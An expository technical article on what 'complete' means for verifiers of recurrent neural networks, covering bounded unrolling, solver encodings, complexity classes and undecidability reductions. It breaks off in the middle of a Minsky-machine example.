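# What completeness can mean when verifying recurrent neural networks over sequences of any length

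## Recurrent networks, unbounded properties and the meaning of "complete"

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it applies the same function to the new item and the hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step. This vector holds everything the network retains about earlier items. RNNs are used in machine translation, speaker recognition and health applications, and as controllers that choose an action at each step based on a stream of observations.

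Verifying a network means proving mathematically, rather than by testing examples, that it never does some specified bad thing. Researchers have built many verifiers for feed-forward networks, which map a single input to a single output and keep no memory. They call some of these verifiers complete, meaning roughly that the tool settles every question if it has enough time. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) complicate that description because their users often do not know how long the sequence will be. A controller may run for ten steps or ten million, and a proof about the first ten steps does not cover the eleventh.

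### The network and its safety property

In the simplest design, the Elman network, the hidden state hₜ after step t depends on the previous state hₜ₋₁ and the current input xₜ:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and f is an activation function applied to each coordinate separately. Common choices are ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which is piecewise linear (made of finitely many linear pieces), and tanh, which is smooth. The computation starts from a fixed state h₀, and an output map of the same kind, yₜ = g(V hₜ + c), turns each hidden state into an output. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, recommends viewing the network as an automaton with infinitely many states, where the states are the hidden vectors and each input vector moves the automaton from one state to another. Verification then becomes a reachability question of a kind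 that people who check programs and circuits have studied for decades.

Other recurrent designs also carry a state from one step to the next, but they update it differently. LSTM and GRU cells add gates that control how much of the old state is kept. State space models compute the new state as a linear function of the old one, with coefficients that may depend on the input.

A safety property specifies a set of allowed inputs and a set of bad outputs, and it holds if no allowed input sequence leads to a bad output. Verifiers usually search for a violation. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) write a query as an input condition, a network, a violation condition and a number of steps. Any input sequence that satisfies the whole query is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

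The horizon of such a query is the largest number of steps it covers. An unbounded property has no horizon and must hold for input sequences of every finite length. Infinite sequences need not be considered, since any violation happens at a specific step. An unbounded safety property is therefore equivalent to an infinite list of bounded ones, one for each horizon, all of which must hold. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, treat the bounded and unbounded questions as separate problems. This separation is justified because unrolling (copying the RNN once per step) reduces the question to one about a feed-forward network when the horizon is fixed, but no such reduction is available when the length has no limit.

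### A network with one unit

A network with a single hidden number is enough to show the difference:

vₜ = ReLU(w vₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with v₀ = 0 and every xₜ between −3 and 3

The output is v itself. When the weight w is positive, increasing the state or the input never makes the next state smaller, so v is largest when every input is 3. The largest value v can take after t steps is then w times the largest value after t − 1 steps, plus 3.

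In the running example of Jacoby and colleagues, w = 1 and the largest value v can take at step t is 3t. They ask whether v can reach 16 within five steps. It cannot, since its maximum at step 5 is 15. So "v stays below 16" is true up to horizon 5 but fails at step 6, when v can reach 18. The answer for horizon 5 is still correct, but it would be a mistake to read it as a statement about the network in general.

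Now take w = 1/2. The largest value of v at step t is 6(1 − 2⁻ᵗ), which gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625 for the first four steps. The property "v stays below 6" holds at every length, although v gets arbitrarily close to 6. No smaller bound holds at every length, and "v stays below 5.999" is already false at step 13. Checking one horizon after another gives the right answer each time but never proves the property, because there are always longer sequences left to check.

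An inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the initial states and that no step can leave, does give a proof. For w = 1/2, the interval from 0 up to but not including 6 works. It contains the starting value 0. If v is below 6, then v/2 is below 3, so adding an input of at most 3 keeps the sum below 6, and ReLU keeps the result from going negative. No step leaves the interval, and the interval contains no bad value, so the property holds at every length.

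Finding the set is the difficult part. The interval from 0 to 6, including 6, is also an inductive invariant, but it does not help here because 6 is a bad value. The interval from 0 to 5.9 contains no bad values, but it is not inductive, because a single step leads from 5.9 to 5.95. Tools commonly restrict the search to a template, meaning sets of one fixed form with free parameters. For w = 1, no bounded interval can work, because the state can always grow by another 3. Jacoby and colleagues count the time step as part of the state, so that the invariant can be a bound that rises by 3 at each step. This settles the query at horizon 5, but it cannot show that v stays below 16 forever, because that is false.

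### Soundness, completeness and decidability

A verifier may report "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", or it may never stop. It is sound if it reports "safe" only when the property holds in the stated mathematical model. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time and memory, correctly reports "safe" or "unsafe" for every instance of a stated class.

That definition includes soundness because soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always reports "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a definition under which a verifier is complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. The paper points out that an ordinary search for adversarial inputs is then complete, as long as it returns "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search certifies every true property, because there are no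 violations to find, but it also certifies any false property whose violations it misses.

Papers in the field define completeness differently. *FAME* (2026), a work on explaining the decisions of networks, also equates it with the ability to certify whatever is true, and lists soundness separately. *E-Globe* (2026) uses a stronger definition, under which the verifier must either certify the network or produce a counterexample on every instance. The meaning can even shift within one paper. Hosseini and colleagues call their method for bounded properties, which uses mixed-integer linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints with some whole-number variables), "sound and complete (i.e., exact)". A few pages later they also call a procedure complete that looks for a path returning to an earlier state without meeting a goal, although it can answer only "false" or "unknown". Under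 the definition above, the first method is complete for the bounded problem, while the second is useful but not complete for any problem.

In the theory of computation, a problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct answer on every instance. A class of networks and properties therefore has a complete verifier exactly when its verification problem is decidable. The definition sets no limit on running time, so an algorithm that would need longer than the age of the universe still counts.

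A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every "yes" instance but may run forever on a "no" instance. For a ReLU network with rational weights, where linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and bad outputs, the question "can some allowed sequence reach a bad output?" is semi-decidable. The algorithm checks horizon 1, then horizon 2, and so on until it finds a violation. On the network with w = 1 and the threshold 16, it stops in the sixth round. On the network with w = 1/2 and the threshold 6, it never stops, and someone watching it run cannot tell whether it will stop later. For rational weights and exact arithmetic, no second search is guaranteed to find a proof for every safe network. If one existed, running the two searches side by side would always give an answer.

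In "NP-complete", the word "complete" describes how hard a problem is, not the quality of a verifier, which can confuse newcomers. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, and an NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose certificates may be exponentially long. All of these problems are decidable, but RE-complete problems, the hardest of the semi-decidable ones, are not.

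### What a claim of completeness has to name

Nobody can check a claim that a verifier is complete for RNNs unless the claim specifies the class of networks, the activation function, the arithmetic and the range of sequence lengths. Changing any one of these can turn a true claim into one that no verifier could satisfy.

Whether a complete verifier exists depends on the class of networks, even among ReLU networks with exact arithmetic. For the one-unit network with a positive rational weight w, the property "v stays below c" holds at every length exactly when w is less than 1 and c is at least 3/(1 − w). A short program can test this condition and is therefore a complete verifier for unbounded properties of this form, but no complete verifier exists for ReLU RNNs in general.

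Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, isolate the effect of sequence length. They study ReLU networks with layers at most four units wide that take their own output as the next input and receive nothing else after the initial state. They ask whether some starting point in one region ever reaches another region. The problem is NP-complete when the time bound is written in unary, where a bound of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. It is NEXP-complete when the bound is written in binary, where 1,000 takes ten digits, and RE-complete when there is no bound. The networks, activation function and arithmetic are the same in all three results.

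Arithmetic has an equally large effect. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, ask whether a state space model accepts at least one input sequence. This is undecidable with arbitrary precision, and remains so even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With a constant number of bits, it is PSPACE-complete for models in which each coordinate of the state has its own multiplier. Arithmetic also matters without recurrence. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) lists reachability as NP-complete over the rationals and PSPACE-complete in some limited-precision settings.

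For the one-unit network, the answer depends on the arithmetic. With w = 1/2 and exact arithmetic, v never reaches 6. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic under the standard rounding rule (to the nearest representable number, with ties going to the one whose last bit is 0), a constant input of 3 brings v to exactly 6 at step 25. A verifier that reports "safe" is therefore right about the exact network and wrong about the floating-point one, though both have the same weights. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), for example, states that "sound" refers to the network in real arithmetic and not to a deployed 32-bit one.

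Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property of a feed-forward ReLU network that can be written with linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers. If the networks may also use tanh, the sigmoid function and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, the decidability of this task is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's open question of whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable when the exponential function is added. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026), a recent work on Tarski's question, still relies on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, for its main conclusion. Verifier designers therefore cannot assume that exact completeness is possible for smooth activation functions, even for one step. Bournez and colleagues describe a fixed tolerance as the standard remedy.

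An older use of "complete" comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that replaces exact sets of states with simpler shapes that contain them, such as boxes. In this theory, an approximation is complete if it loses only the precision that the shape makes unavoidable. Xie and Alanwar apply this idea to recurrent networks under the name "exact in time". Together with the senses that depend on length, arithmetic, templates and tolerances, this gives six possible meanings of completeness for an RNN.

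| Sense of "complete" | What the claim must fix | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a horizon | A piecewise linear network, exact arithmetic and a number of steps T | The correct yes or no for all sequences of at most T steps |
| For every length, in exact arithmetic | A class of networks with rational weights | The correct yes or no for an unbounded property (impossible for ReLU RNNs in general) |
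| For fixed-width arithmetic | The number of bits and the rounding rule | The correct yes or no at every length, for the network as the machine computes it |
| Relative to a template | A form of inductive invariant | An invariant of that form whenever one exists that proves the property |
| Exact in time | A shape, such as a box, and a kind of update | Bounds that are the tightest of that shape after any number of steps |
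| Up to a margin | A tolerance | The correct answer except in cases that fall within the tolerance |

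## Completeness up to a fixed sequence length

Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks when the sequence length T is fixed. They unroll the recurrent network into a feed-forward one and use a solver to determine whether any allowed input sequence leads to a violation. The result is exact, but the computation required rises steeply with T.

### Turning a recurrent network into one query

For the one-unit network with w = 1 and the property "v stays below 16" up to horizon 5, a verifier builds the query as follows.

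1. It makes five copies of the network, one per step. The copies share the same weights, but each has its own input variable xₜ and its own state variable vₜ.
2. It links the copies with the constraints v₀ = 0 and vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + xₜ).
3. It adds the condition on the inputs, −3 ≤ xₜ ≤ 3 for every t.
4. It adds the negation of the property: v₁ ≥ 16, or v₂ ≥ 16, and so on up to v₅ ≥ 16.

Any values that satisfy all of these constraints give each input of a counterexample. The "or" in the last item is easy to leave out, but it is necessary. A query that contains only v₅ ≥ 16 checks only the fifth step, so it can miss a violation at step 3 if the network satisfies the property again at step 5.

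Two kinds of solver can answer the query exactly. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines logical case-splitting with linear arithmetic, and tries each ReLU as "on" or "off" where it has to. A mixed-integer solver needs the same choice in the form of a variable δ that is 0 or 1. For y = ReLU(z), the usual "big-M" encoding is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ

where M is a constant at least as large as any value z can take, positive or negative. Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. In the example, the argument of the ReLU never exceeds 15 in size within five steps, so M = 15 works. A smaller M would cut off some real runs of the network, and the solver could then report "safe" wrongly.

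In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) applied this method to recurrent controllers, where each action changes what the controller observes next. They gave two ways to unroll a network and proved that both unrolled networks produce the same outputs as the original on every sequence of the chosen length. An unrolled network is feed-forward and receives the whole sequence at once, so it has to carry information about later inputs through its layers until it is needed. "Input on start" multiplies every input by its weight matrix in the first layer and carries the results forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one only at its own time step. A single ReLU unit would turn a negative number into 0, so Bollig uses two units and the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) to pass a signed value through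 a ReLU layer unchanged.

### Why the answer is always right

Hosseini and colleagues prove that bounded verification is decidable for every system that can be described by linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Their Theorem 1 allows several agents and an environment that may respond in more than one way.

In any run of the unrolled network, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its argument through, or off, giving 0. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every state is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant, and a run follows the pattern exactly when its inputs satisfy a certain list of linear inequalities. The negated property is equivalent to finitely many alternatives, each also a list of linear inequalities. For each pattern and each alternative, linear programming determines whether any inputs satisfy both lists, and with rational numbers it always halts with an exact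 answer. A network with N ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the procedure halts. Any inputs it finds form a counterexample, and if it finds none, the property holds because every run follows some pattern.

In their published proof, which differs slightly from the argument above, Hosseini and colleagues first show that a verifier can decide a single inequality at a single step. They then state that if it can decide two formulas, it can also decide their combinations with "and", "or" and "not". But deciding two formulas separately is not enough to decide their combination with "or". In the one-unit network, every run satisfies "v₁ ≤ 1 or v₁ ≥ 1", yet neither half holds for every run. The theorem still holds, because the verifier can negate the whole formula and check it in one query, as in the earlier argument.

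The theorem applies to the system that the inequalities describe. The pendulum and lunar lander in the experiments below obey equations with trigonometric functions, which the researchers replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. Their verifiers are complete for these approximated systems, and an answer holds for the original equations only to the extent that the approximations do. Completeness also requires a solver that computes with exact rational numbers.

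Piecewise linearity is sufficient for complete verification at a fixed horizon, but not necessary. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. A recurrent network that multiplies signals together but uses no exponentials therefore also has a complete verifier at any fixed horizon. Such a verifier is hardly practical, since Bollig notes that later algorithms need doubly exponential time.

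### Networks with tanh and sigmoid units

No complete verifier is known for networks that use tanh or the sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), both of which contain exponentials.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that verifying such networks is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. The networks may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a logarithmic unit, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

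One direction of the equivalence is straightforward. The statement y = σ(z) is the same as y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ, and similar equations describe the other units, so a procedure that decides statements about real numbers and exponentials would also verify networks. The other direction builds exponentials out of network units. For any r between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r) = ln r

because the terms in ln(1 − r) and ln(1 + r) cancel. A query can express an inverse such as y = σ⁻¹(r) simply by requiring σ(y) = r. For r ≥ 1, NLReLU(r − 1) is already ln r. Reading y = ln r backwards gives the exponential function, and xy = e^(ln x + ln y) gives the product of two positive numbers. A complete verifier for these networks could therefore settle any statement about addition, multiplication and exponentials, and in doing so would solve Tarski's problem.

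This result covers general queries, which may mix all four kinds of unit and relate inputs and outputs by arbitrary linear conditions. Bollig's version also allows quantifiers such as "for every x there is a y". Most safety questions are much simpler reachability queries about whether an output can reach the threshold c when the inputs come from a given box. The equivalence does not show that such queries about a network with only tanh units are as hard as Tarski's problem.

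Most individual reachability queries are solvable. A program can enclose the network's largest output in ever narrower intervals by splitting the box and computing with more digits. If the largest output differs from c, the interval eventually lies entirely above or below c, and the program stops. It runs forever only when the two are exactly equal, and a general way to recognise such ties is missing.

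The one-unit network shows how soon this difficulty arises. With tanh in place of ReLU and w = 1/2, the largest state after one step is tanh 3. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that e raised to any nonzero algebraic power is transcendental. This implies that tanh 3 is transcendental, so it never equals a rational threshold and the program always stops. The largest state after two steps is tanh(3 + ½ tanh 3), and the theorem doesn't apply to it because 3 + ½ tanh 3 is not algebraic.

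Restricting the form of the query does not remove the problem for networks in general. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any quantifier-free query with linear conditions into a reachability query by moving the conditions into the network. A tolerance does help. If the verifier may be wrong about outputs within a fixed distance of the threshold, ties no longer matter and reachability becomes NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

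### The size of the query

For ReLU networks, where the guarantee is firm, the practical obstacle is the size of the query. The procedure of Akintunde and colleagues adds a new unrolled network for every step of the closed loop. The network that computes the action at step 3 reads the first three observations, and the one for step 4 reads the first four, so the query encodes the same hidden states repeatedly. For a controller with 16 hidden units, the query grows from 273 variables at one step to 11,130 at eight steps with input on start, or 4,970 with input on demand. Both series of published counts fit a cubic polynomial exactly, since the number of networks, their depth and the number of inputs carried forward in each layer all grow with the horizon.

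Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid the repetition by treating the hidden state as a variable in the query. To build the constraints for step t, the algorithm first calls itself to build those for step t − 1. It then adds one set of variables for the environment and hidden state at step t, and a constraint that one step of the system leads from the old values to the new. At t = 0 it returns the constraints on the initial states. The solver then maximises the quantity that the property bounds and compares the result with the limit. If one step needs m variables, t steps need at most (t + 1)m, so the query grows linearly with t, whereas the older one grew cubically. Hosseini and colleagues extend this recursive encoding to several agents.

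Hosseini and colleagues also try a cheaper method before the exact one. Bound propagation computes an interval for every variable at each step from the intervals at the step before. It is sound but not complete, because it forgets how the variables depend on each other. Their example is a small network with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and an output z that starts at 0:

zₜ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁)

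Bound propagation computes a separate interval for each inner ReLU, from 0 to 1 for the first and from 0 to 2 for the second, which allows z to rise by 1 at every step. It can therefore prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. In fact, z stays at 0 because the sum of the two inner terms is never positive. The sum is −2x₁ if x₂ ≥ x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. The exact encoding proves the bound because it preserves the relationship between the two terms.

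The intervals still help the exact solver. Here they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU applied to it is always on and needs no 0–1 variable. Hosseini and colleagues use the term "adaptive splitting" for removing all such unneeded variables before the search begins.

A newer exact method computes whole sets of states instead of answering one query at a time. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) represents these sets as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope is the set of points that a linear formula produces from some variables between −1 and 1 and others that are exactly −1 or 1, subject to linear equations. It can describe a union of many polyhedra, which is the kind of set a ReLU network produces from a simple starting region. For ReLU controllers and plants that are themselves recurrent networks, the method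 computes exactly the states that the system can occupy at step t. It also computes the starting states that lead to a chosen target at step t.

Zhang and Xu describe this as reachability without unrolling, since they never build the large feed-forward network. Their algorithm still goes through the steps one at a time up to a chosen T, so its completeness is likewise bounded. Each ReLU that may be on or off adds a binary variable, and a user can cap the number of these variables to keep the sets manageable. The algorithm then ranks the undecided ReLUs by how much error a simpler description would introduce, and approximates those beyond the cap. The resulting sets may include states that the system never reaches, so the method is no longer complete.

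### How long the solvers take

In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool, RNSVerify, on the 16-unit controller, which they had trained to keep a pendulum upright. They checked whether the pendulum could lean more than a given angle to the left after exactly n steps, for n from 1 to 8 and four different angles. On a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory, the eight-step queries took between 240 and 693 seconds with input on start, but about 0.7 seconds with input on demand. For the largest angle, input on demand took 32 seconds at seven steps but less than one second at eight. The eight-step query was probably faster because a solver can stop at the first violation it finds, while a "safe" answer requires it to rule out every pattern. In one counterexample, the controller kept pushing the pendulum in the direction it was already falling for three steps.

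Hosseini and Lomuscio's short paper contains no experiments, but Hosseini and colleagues later timed all three methods on a larger controller with two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The controller steers a simulated lunar lander in wind, and the property limits the lander's tilt at step t. They used a 16-core workstation and stopped any run that reached 10,000 seconds. The times below, in seconds, are for the tightest of three tilt limits, π/30.

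| Step t | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | Recursive encoding with bounds and splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and colleagues report that their method is around an order of magnitude faster than the 2023 method for larger steps, but at step 10 it is 3.5 to 4.1 times faster, depending on the limit. The speedup is far larger in the first steps, where bound propagation alone is enough to decide the question. Between steps 7 and 10, the newest method's running time grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step. If that rate continued, step 20 would take about eleven hours and step 30 about six weeks. In another test, with two or four agents that each had two recurrent layers of 8 units,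 the time grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes unrolling as exponential in the horizon. This is true of the worst-case search, but the size of the unrolled network grows only polynomially. The lander's controller has 64 recurrent ReLU units, so ten steps give up to 2⁶⁴⁰ activation patterns, of which a good solver examines a tiny fraction.

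The problem is already NP-hard for a single step, so recurrence is not the only source of the difficulty. Bollig shows this by encoding 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part clauses. If the inputs r₁, r₂ and r₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is the truth value of a clause. Another small group of units computes ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½ − r) − ½, which is 0 only when r is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 for each input forces the inputs to be truth values.

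Because complete verification is so computationally demanding, much recent work on recurrent networks gives it up even at a fixed length. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) calls SMT and mixed-integer solvers "more complete but less scalable", treating "complete" as a matter of degree, roughly like "precise". Its method starts from approximate bounds and refines them at the hidden units that matter most, since an error at one step can compound at later ones. Approximate methods can also scale poorly with length. When Xie and Alanwar ran CROWN, a widely used method based on linear bounds, on gated networks, the time per bound grew roughly with the square of the distance between 16 and 64 tokens. A tighter variant, α-CROWN, ran out of memory at distance 16. They ran no complete verifier for comparison.

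### Why it matters how the length is written

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, which includes the horizon. Writing the horizon in binary instead of unary shortens the input without changing the verifier's work, so the same running time is much larger relative to the input's length.

Alsmann and Lange study whether a state space model that reads words over a finite alphabet accepts at least one word of at most n symbols. This is a safety question if "accept" stands for a bad output. The problem is NP-complete when n is written in unary. It is in NP because an accepted word is a short certificate, which a computer can check by running the model.

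The proof of hardness uses zero-one integer programming, the problem of deciding whether some of the columns of a given matrix add up to a given vector. Each symbol stands for a column. When the model reads a symbol, it adds that column to one half of its state and increases a counter for the symbol in the other half. At the end of the sequence, it accepts if the sum equals the given vector and no counter exceeds 1. The construction needs only a state that can accumulate sums, so it works without gates.

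When n is written in binary, k digits can denote a length close to 2ᵏ, so the certificate may be exponentially long. This places the problem in NEXPTIME. Alsmann and Lange also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard for models with diagonal gates, in which each coordinate of the state has its own multiplier that may depend on the current input. They translate formulas of temporal logic, which describe how events follow one another, into such models. A satisfiable formula of size s has a satisfying sequence of at most s·2ˢ items. Binary notation expresses that bound in little more than s digits, so the translation stays short. In unary, writing the bound would take exponentially many symbols, so the proof would fail.

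This proof relies on the gates because, to track a condition such as "p holds until q does", the model must keep or erase part of its memory depending on the current input. Time-invariant models multiply the state by the same matrix at every step and cannot do this in the same way, and Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness for them. When the length is written in binary, the exact complexity is open for both kinds of model, but it is known to be NEXP-complete for the iterated ReLU networks of Bournez and colleagues.

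People type the horizon as a decimal number, where one more digit means ten times as many steps, so the results for horizons encoded in binary describe the difficulty they should expect. The results for unary encoding describe how much computation is needed once a tool has written out a copy of the network for every step.

### What a bounded answer says about longer sequences

A violation found at any horizon also disproves the unbounded property, because the solver returns a specific input sequence that leads to a bad output, and no later step can undo it. Hosseini and colleagues refuted an unbounded property this way for a 16-unit controller that was supposed to keep a pole balanced on a cart forever. The refutation took less than three seconds for each of the four angle limits they tried.

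The answer "no violation up to T" does not rule out a violation at step T + 1. For every T, the state of the one-unit network with w = 1 stays below 3T + 1 up to step T but can exceed it at step T + 1. The earlier example with horizon 5 and threshold 16 is the case T = 5. Hence no single horizon is enough for all networks. A particular network and property may have a completeness threshold, which is a horizon such that if the property holds up to it, the property holds for every length. However, a series of "safe" answers does not show whether this threshold exists or what it is.

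By contrast, a bounded check can prove a property that requires something good to happen eventually, but failing the check does not refute it. If every run of the pendulum reaches the upright position within 20 steps, then every run reaches it eventually. If some run has not reached it after 20 steps, it may still do so at step 21. Refuting the property takes evidence that a run can avoid the goal forever, such as a path that returns to an earlier state.

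## Why no verifier is complete for rational weights and every length

For ReLU networks with rational weights and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can answer every safety question about sequences of every length. All the proofs use a reduction, which turns each instance of a problem no algorithm can solve into a safety question about a network, with the same answer. A complete verifier for these questions could be used to solve that problem, so no such verifier exists.

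One of the two reductions below uses the hidden state to store a growing string in the digits of a single number, and the other uses it only to count. Counting needs far fewer bits, which matters when precision is limited.

### A string puzzle inside a ReLU network

Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946, resembles dominoes. Each tile has one binary string on its top half and another on its bottom half. The player has unlimited copies of each tile and must lay one or more in a row so that the top halves spell the same string as the bottom halves. Here is a puzzle with two tiles:

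| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 |
| B | 110 | 10 |

Laying A and then B solves it, since both rows read 1110. The order B, A fails, with 1101 on top and 1011 below.

The reduction Bollig presents needs every string on a tile to start with 1, as these do. Replacing each 0 with 10 and each 1 with 11 makes any other set of tiles meet this condition without changing the solutions. The reduction then stores each row as a fraction by writing it backwards after a binary point. The string 110 becomes 0.011 in binary, or 3/8. Because every row starts with 1, every binary fraction ends in 1, so different rows have different fractions. Without that condition, the strings 1 and 01 would both become 1/2.

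Writing the row backwards makes it easy to add a tile. A new digit u at the end of the row changes its fraction p to (p + u)/2. A new string of k digits therefore divides p by 2ᵏ and adds the string's own fraction. With p for the top row and q for the bottom row, the rules are

tile A: p becomes p/2 + 1/2, and q becomes q/4 + 3/4

tile B: p becomes p/8 + 3/8, and q becomes q/4 + 1/4

Both fractions start at 0, and the tiles solve the puzzle when p and q are equal after at least one tile.

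| Tiles laid | Top row | p | Bottom row | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 11 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| B | 110 | 3/8 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| A, B | 1110 | 7/16 | 1110 | 7/16 | 0 |
| B, A | 1101 | 11/16 | 1011 | 13/16 | −1/8 |

Bollig uses probabilistic finite automata to get from these rules to a network. Such an automaton moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. Its value on a word is the probability that it ends in an accepting state. Two states are enough for the top row, where p is the probability of being in the accepting state. On reading B, the automaton moves from the rejecting to the accepting state with probability 3/8, and stays in the accepting state with probability 1/2. The new value is 3/8 · (1 − p) + 1/2 · p, which is p/8 + 3/8, as the rule for tile B requires. A similar automaton computes q.

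Bollig then combines the two automata into one that tosses a fair coin to choose between running the automaton for p and running the automaton for q with acceptance and rejection swapped. The combined automaton accepts with probability 1/2 · (p + 1 − q), which equals 1/2 exactly when p = q.

The automaton has a separate matrix of probabilities for each letter, but a recurrent network has to use the same weights at every step. Bollig's solution is a separate unit for each combination of a state and the last letter read. For the top row, rA and sA hold the probabilities of the rejecting and accepting states if the last tile was A, and rB and sB hold them if it was B. The input (xA, xB) is (1, 0) for tile A and (0, 1) for tile B. The new values are

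rA′ = ReLU(½(rA + rB) + xA − 1)

sA′ = ReLU(½(rA + rB) + (sA + sB) + xA − 1)

rB′ = ReLU(⅝(rA + rB) + ½(sA + sB) + xB − 1)

sB′ = ReLU(⅜(rA + rB) + ½(sA + sB) + xB − 1)

When the input is A, the term xA − 1 is 0, and the units for A receive the right probabilities. The units for B receive a probability minus 1, which is never positive, so ReLU sets them to 0. If rA starts at 1 and the other units start at 0, the input A gives rA = sA = 1/2. The input B then gives rB = 9/16 and sB = 7/16, and the units for A return to 0. At every step, p is sA + sB.

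Four more units compute q in the same way, and the output is p − q. The property "the output is never 0" fails for this network at step 2. For any set of tiles, the same construction gives a network that has the property exactly when the puzzle has no solution. (Bollig's own network has a sigmoid output unit that compares the combined automaton's probability with a threshold.)

Bollig's theorem also covers strict thresholds, so the difficulty does not depend on exact ties, even though the bad output here is a single point. The same example shows why. After n tiles, both p and q are multiples of 8⁻ⁿ, because no string on a tile has more than three digits. If p and q differ, they therefore differ by at least 8⁻ⁿ. We can add a unit g that starts at 1 and is divided by 8 at each step. The rows then agree exactly when −g < p − q < g, so strict inequalities are enough to describe the violation.

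The two-tile puzzle only illustrates the method, because Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, Juhani Karhumäki and Grzegorz Rozenberg proved in 1982 that an algorithm can solve every puzzle with two tiles. Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that no algorithm can solve every puzzle with five. For five tiles, the construction above needs two states for each of five letters in each of two rows, or 20 hidden units in total, so no verifier is complete even for ReLU networks of that size.

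### Two counters and a program

A Minsky machine is a simple computer with two counters that hold whole numbers and a finite program. Each line of the program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if the counter is 0. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can compute anything a computer can, and that no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever stops.

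In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that carries out one step of such a program each time it runs. They study a control loop with a feed-forward network as the controller, and they make the controlled system trivial, so that the network's output becomes the next state. The state consists of three numbers, the current line pc and the counters c and d.

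A small group of units recognises whether the program is at line ℓ:

u = ReLU(pc − ℓ + 1), a = ReLU(u − 2 ReLU(u − 1))

The value a is 1 if pc = ℓ and 0 if pc is any other whole number. The instructions then take the following form, apart from small differences in how Schilling and Zimmermann wire the units.

| Instruction on line ℓ | Effect on the counter | Effect on pc |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to c | c becomes c + a | pc becomes pc + a |
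| Subtract 1 from c, if c is positive | c becomes ReLU(c − a) | pc becomes pc + a |
| If c = 0, go to line m | none | pc becomes pc + a + (m − ℓ − 1)z, with z = ReLU(a − c) |

In the jump instruction, z is 1 only if the program is at line ℓ and the counter is 0. The network evaluates every line in parallel and adds up the changes. Only the current line makes a change, because a is 0 for all the others. The program stops if and only if pc reaches the number of the last line.

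A three-line program shows how this works:

0: add 1 to c

1: if d = 0, go to line 0

2: stop

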